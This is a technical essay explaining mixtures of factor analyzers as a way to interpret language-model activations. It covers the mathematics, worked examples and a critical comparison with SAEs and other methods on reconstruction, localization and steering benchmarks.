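K-means and VQLC assign each activation to one group and discard how it differs from the others in that group. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) also uses groups, which it calls regions, but gives each activation a probability for every region and a few coordinates for its position within its region. The method, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), dates from 1996, and Shafran and colleagues believe they are the first to apply it to language models.

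### A region and an offset

Factor analysis explains data with many dimensions as the result of a few hidden factors plus noise. An MFA contains many factor analyzers, each with its own centre. To generate an activation, the model picks region k with probability πₖ, draws a short list of coordinates z from a standard bell curve, and computes

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the centre of the region. Each column of Wₖ, called a loading, is a direction in which activations in the region vary together. The noise ε is independent for each entry of the activation. A region is therefore a flattened cloud, wide along its loadings and thin in all other directions. Its covariance is Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ contains the noise variances and is the same for all regions.

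Given an activation, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it came from region k:

P(k | x) = πₖN(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼN(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ)

where N(x; μ, C) is the density at x of a Gaussian (a bell-shaped cloud) with centre μ and covariance C. These are membership probabilities, not the weights of a composition. The best estimate of the coordinates within region k is

ẑₖ = (I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹WₖᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μₖ)

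This is a regression of the offset x − μₖ on the loadings, with the result pulled slightly towards zero. The reconstruction blends the regions' separate reconstructions:

x ≈ Σₖ P(k | x)(μₖ + Wₖẑₖ)

For example, take a single region in the plane with centre (4, 1), one loading (0, 2) and noise variance 1. The activation (4.3, 6) has an offset of (0.3, 5) from the centre. The formula gives ẑ = 10/5 = 2, so the reconstruction is (4, 1) + 2 × (0, 2) = (4, 5). The rest of the offset counts as noise.

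Rotating the loadings within the subspace they span leaves the covariance unchanged. The data therefore can't determine the individual loadings, and only the subspace as a whole has a fixed interpretation.

### Broad and narrow regions

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve MFAs with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten loadings per region. Six used activations from layer 6 or 18 of Gemma 2 2B, and six used activations from layer 8 or 22 of Llama 3.1 8B. They ran k-means on 4 million activations to get initial centres, then used gradient descent to maximise the likelihood of 100 million activations from The Pile, a large collection of text.

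Some regions are narrow, such as one in Llama for the word "National" in different contexts, while others are broad, such as one for film genres. To see what a region represents, the researchers moved activations towards its centre, or along one of its loadings, and checked which words became more likely. Moving towards the centre of the film region promoted "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". One of the region's loadings promoted "fantasy" and "realms", and another promoted "detective" and "spy". In the "National" region, one loading promoted sports words and another promoted words for political bodies.

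GPT-5-mini labelled 50 regions from each MFA as broad or narrow. In Gemma, narrow regions became more common as the number of regions grew, while Llama's stayed mostly broad even at 32,000 regions. On a sample of 29 regions, three human annotators agreed perfectly with each other and with GPT-5-mini. The researchers also labelled whether each loading separated meanings or surface features such as capital letters, but the human annotators agreed much less on this (a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

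A concept can also extend over several regions. For example, neighbouring regions for happiness, surprise and other feelings together cover "emotions". For 670 regions from the MFAs with 8,000 regions, the study used a language model to judge how many of the three nearest regions had the same theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, at least two in 36%, and all three in 20%, so about 39% of neighbours matched on average. The study doesn't report how often randomly chosen regions match. That rate would probably be low, but not zero when many regions share themes like "places" or "punctuation".

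An analyst who counts how often Llama represents emotions therefore needs to include every region in the neighbourhood. Counting only one region would miss most cases, much as counting only one latent does when an SAE has split a concept across several.

### Why the probabilities can be nearly all or nothing

Take two regions with equal weights and the same spherical covariance, with variance σ² in every direction. Most of Bayes' rule then cancels, which leaves

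ln [P(1 | x) / P(2 | x)] = (‖x − μ₂‖² − ‖x − μ₁‖²) / 2σ²

The log odds are half the difference in squared distance, divided by the variance. Every dimension contributes to this difference, so tiny contributions add up across the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations.

| Extra squared distance to region 2, per dimension | Log odds | Odds for region 1 | Membership in region 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
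| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.0001σ² | 0.12 | 1.1 to 1 | 53% |
| 0.001σ² | 1.15 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 0.01σ² | 11.52 | about 100,000 to 1 | 99.999% |

An activation typically lies about √2304 = 48σ from the centre of its own region. In the last row, the other centre would be 48.24σ away, only half a percent farther.

Mixed memberships occur only in a thin band between the regions. If the centres are 20σ apart, membership in one region rises from 10% to 90% over 0.22σ of the line between them, about 1% of its length.

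The regions of a trained MFA aren't spherical, which can make the boundary between two regions more gradual. If both have a loading along the line between their centres, with a variance of 100σ² in that direction, the band becomes 100 times as wide, at 22σ, and the regions overlap heavily. So neighbouring regions on one theme could share activations even if distant regions don't.

But the model may also be too confident, because it treats all variation outside the ten loadings as independent noise, while real activations probably vary together in many more than ten directions. Suppose the 2,304 entries came in groups of ten identical copies. The last row of the table would then contain only a tenth as much independent evidence, and the correct odds would be about 3 to 1, but a model that assumed independence would still give 100,000 to 1. A membership of 99.999% can therefore result from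 the noise assumption, and doesn't prove that the activation clearly belongs to one region.

Shafran and colleagues don't report how concentrated their probabilities are, though they write that an MFA "commits to a single component". Their plots of reconstructions show two steps, one to a centre and one along an offset, and for one benchmark they assign each activation to its most likely region. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, found that keeping only the most likely region barely changed how much variance their MFAs explained. Nearly hard memberships would produce this result, although overlapping regions could also give similar reconstructions.

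This would be easy to check directly, since Shafran and colleagues released their trained MFAs. Because the probabilities sum to one, the effective number of regions for an activation is 1/ΣP(k | x)². Computing the probabilities for many tokens would show how often this number exceeds, say, 1.1, and whether the regions that share an activation are neighbours.

### Where a second concept can go

If an activation belongs almost entirely to one region, the offset has to represent any other concept. Memberships alone can't represent a sum of concepts, even when they are evenly split. Suppose the centre of a "dog" region is (1, 0), the centre of a "grass" region is (0, 1), and a photo with both has the activation (1, 1). The activation is equally far from the two centres, so each region gets a probability of one half, and blending the centres gives (0.5, 0.5), which has only half of each concept.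 But if the "dog" region has a loading in the direction of "grass", its centre plus an offset can come close to (1, 1).

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs that SAEs on Gemma 2 2B need around 200 active latents to avoid mixing concepts. Some of those latents would be active throughout a region, so the region's centre could include them, but ten coordinates, one per loading, can't record the separate strengths of 100 others.

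Fel and colleagues tested methods on activations that really are sums of concepts. They built 128 artificial concepts, half of them lines and half curved shapes such as circles and spheres, and made each activation by adding four of them. They then measured how much of the variance in each concept's contribution a method could recover from the unit that best matched that concept.

| Method | Variance recovered |
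|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizers | 93% to 97% |
| MFA, with its subspaces added together | 88% |
| TopK SAE | 53% |
| MFA as published | 38% |

A block-sparse featurizer resembles an SAE whose latents come in small groups. Several groups can be active at once, and each adds a point from its own subspace. The second row of the table uses the subspaces that the MFA had learned, but picks the few that fit an activation best and adds their contributions. That raises recovery from 38% to 88%, so the MFA had found useful subspaces and lost most of the information by choosing one at a time. (Fel and colleagues call this additive reading a heuristic, because it contradicts the model's assumption of one region per activation.)

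The test favours methods that represent activations as sums of concepts, because its activations were constructed as sums. It shows what an MFA loses if real activations are also sums, but it doesn't show whether they are.

### The finding that 75% of SAE features weren't interpretable

Shafran and colleagues compared how well people could interpret the parts of an activation under each method, using 50 activations from The Pile per method. For SAEs, they took the description of every active latent from Neuronpedia, a public website with automatically written descriptions. They then used a language model to judge whether each description was relevant to the token in its context. On 100 judgements, the model agreed with graduate students with a kappa of 0.61. On average, 75% of the active latents were not directly interpretable from the context.

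MFAs had only two parts to judge, the centre and the offset. Centres also had written descriptions. For offsets, students compared the activation with its ten nearest neighbours in the region and the ten farthest points. They counted the offset as interpretable if the activation and its neighbours shared a clear concept that was absent or much weaker in the farthest points.

The interpretability fraction is the combined length of the interpretable parts divided by the combined length of all parts. It averaged 0.96 for MFAs and 0.29 for SAEs.

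The gap is large, but the two methods were tested differently. An SAE latent failed if its description didn't fit, which could happen because the description was poor or because the latent helps the model predict the next word and has little to do with the current one. The ten coordinates of an MFA offset passed or failed together, and nobody had to name them. The full SAE code might also place an activation among similar ones, so applying the neighbour test to SAE codes would make the comparison fairer.

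The lengths also favour MFAs. If a centre has length 10 and the offset has length 3, an interpretable centre alone gives a fraction of 10/13, or 0.77. Part of the centre's length may come from the average of all activations, which every centre includes and which therefore does not distinguish one region from another.

An SAE may also divide a concept among several latents without losing it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that curved concepts in artificial data could be recovered from a trained SAE even when no small set of latents captured them. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun say the same of their earlier work, but add that regrouping the latents takes further analysis and compute. The 75% finding is therefore good evidence that a list of active latents is hard to read, but weaker evidence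 that the SAE's code lacks the information.

The results for reconstruction error are more mixed. The table shows the mean squared error on Wikipedia text, which is comparable only within a row.

| Model and layer | SAE | MFA, 32,000 regions | k-means, 32,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
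| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

Adding offsets to regions reduces error, since k-means has about 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of an MFA. Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs had the lowest error in all settings, but in their results this is true for only two of the four layers. At layer 8 of Llama, even k-means has much lower error than the SAE, which suggests a problem with that SAE or with how it was applied.

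### Finding the part of an activation that holds a fact

Localization tests whether a method can isolate the part of an activation that the model uses for a particular purpose. Shafran and colleagues used two tasks from MIB, a public benchmark: RAVEL, which concerns a city's continent, country or language, and MCQA, which concerns the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. In both, a researcher intervenes on the selected part of an activation and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should.

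The strong supervised baseline, desiderata-based masking (DBM), learns from labelled examples which entries of the activation to select. The researchers also used DBM to select among the parts found by SAEs and MFAs. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the best method on the benchmark, uses labels to learn new directions. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Model | Task | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
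|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | MCQA | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
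| Llama 3.1 8B | MCQA | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beats DBM on five of the eight tasks and SAEs on all eight. For these tests, the researchers trained smaller MFAs than those described above, with 25 to 250 regions, on the benchmark's own training prompts. The SAEs were trained on general text, and some of MFA's lead over them may come from this difference in training data.

Two further experiments tested the contributions of the regions and the offsets. With only the region centres, accuracy on Gemma stayed at 86%, 64% and 59% for continent, language and country, but fell from 80% to 39% on MCQA. With a single factor analyzer, which has offsets but only one region, RAVEL scores again matched the full MFA, but MCQA accuracy fell to 35%.

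RAVEL therefore doesn't require both a region and an offset. One region label per input may be enough for continents because almost every city is on just one continent. The position of the right answer, by contrast, can vary between prompts that are otherwise alike, and for this the model needed both.

### Steering towards a region

Shafran and colleagues also steered the two language models with region centres. An SAE latent supplies a direction, so one adds a multiple of it to the activation. A centre is a location, so they moved the activation part of the way there:

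x′ = (1 − α)x + αμₖ

They generated eight completions of "I think that" at each of 15 values of α. GPT-4o-mini rated each completion from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best α, so it was low if either rating was low.

MFA's median score was about twice that of SAEs on Gemma and a third higher on Llama, except at layer 8 of Llama. MFA also beat a supervised method that uses the difference between average activations with and without the concept. Prompting the model did better than all of these methods, as did ReFT-r1, which learns a steering direction from labelled examples. MFA's completions were slightly less fluent on average, so its advantage came from expressing the concept more strongly.

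In a preliminary test at layer 18 of Gemma, centres scored 0.24 on average when used as locations and 0.12 when added as directions. SAE latents scored 0.20 when added. Much of MFA's advantage therefore seems to come from using centres as locations to move to.

Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion in *MAxBench*. They tested ten methods on concepts with many members, such as animals, countries and days of the week. Each method had to produce varied members of the concept, in fluent text that still followed the user's instruction. On the small model Gemma 3 1B, MFA scored 1.40 out of 2 and SAEs scored 0.99. However, random points around the concept's average activation scored 1.39 without any learned directions. For several methods, starting from this average instead of the origin mattered more than the choice of directions, and the SAE subspaces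 had to start from the origin.

The results for days of the week varied widely between models:

| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA | 1.34 | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| SAE | 0.61 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Single factor analyzer | 1.80 | 1.84 | 1.80 | 1.72 |

The researchers trained the single factor analyzer on sentences about the concept. They trained the MFA on general text and then picked the one region most associated with the concept. Picking only one region could explain the low score on Llama, because the other regions can't compensate if the concept extends over several regions or the chosen region is a poor one.

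### Recognizing a concept in distant regions

Like clustering plus local PCA, an MFA has the drawback that coordinates have no common meaning across regions, because each region learns its own loadings. Neighbouring regions are easy to link by the distance between their centres. But "grass" may occur in regions for dogs, football and picnics that are far apart, and the model does not mark it as the same concept in each.

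It may not even appear in the same part of the description. Suppose half of the photos in a "dog" region are on grass, all photos in a "football" region are, and none in a "kitchen" region are. If grass has a strength of 1 whenever it is present, the model divides it as follows:

| Region | Grass in the centre | Grass in the offset |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.5 | −0.5 or +0.5 |
| Football | 1 | 0 |
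| Kitchen | 0 | 0 |

An offset of zero means that the activation has the average amount of grass for its region, which is the full amount for football photos and none for kitchen photos. An analyst who looked only at offsets would wrongly conclude that grass matters only in dog photos.

Similarly, in Shafran and colleagues' examples from Gemma, countries are the main theme of one region and a variation within another. The first region's centre promotes words such as "continent", "Europe" and "Countries". The second is a narrow region for the word "developing", where a loading promotes "countries", "nations" and "continent".

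Some evidence suggests that offset directions keep their meaning outside their own region. Shafran and colleagues report that adding a loading to an activation from outside the loading's region often still promotes the same narrow theme. They present this as qualitative evidence, so it doesn't show how often the effect fails.

One could test it by checking how much of a loading from one region lies in the subspace of another. A ten-dimensional subspace of a 2,304-dimensional space contains on average only 10/2304, or 0.4%, of the squared length of a random direction. An overlap of 30% between distant regions would be strong evidence of a shared direction, though not necessarily of a concept that a person would recognize. If a researcher already knows the direction p of a concept, projecting the whole reconstruction onto it solves the problem:

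p·x ≈ p·μₖ + p·Wₖẑₖ

In the example, this correctly gives 0 or 1 for dogs, 1 for football and 0 for kitchens. But finding p usually requires labelled examples, as in the first-letter experiments.

Another approach builds the sharing into the model. *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers* (2012) adds a second mixture inside each region, whose parts share the region's loadings. This would give related subregions common coordinates but wouldn't link the dog and football regions. Block-sparse featurizers go further, because a "grass" block would add a point from the same subspace in every photo. The length of its contribution would indicate how much grass there is, and the position within the subspace would indicate what kind.

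In DINOv3, a vision model, Fel and colleagues found that such blocks typically used two to four dimensions, even when they had room for sixteen. The blocks also described the activations in fewer bits than single directions did at the same accuracy. Their experiments on real networks used image models, so it is unclear whether the same holds for the language models on which Shafran and colleagues tested MFAs.
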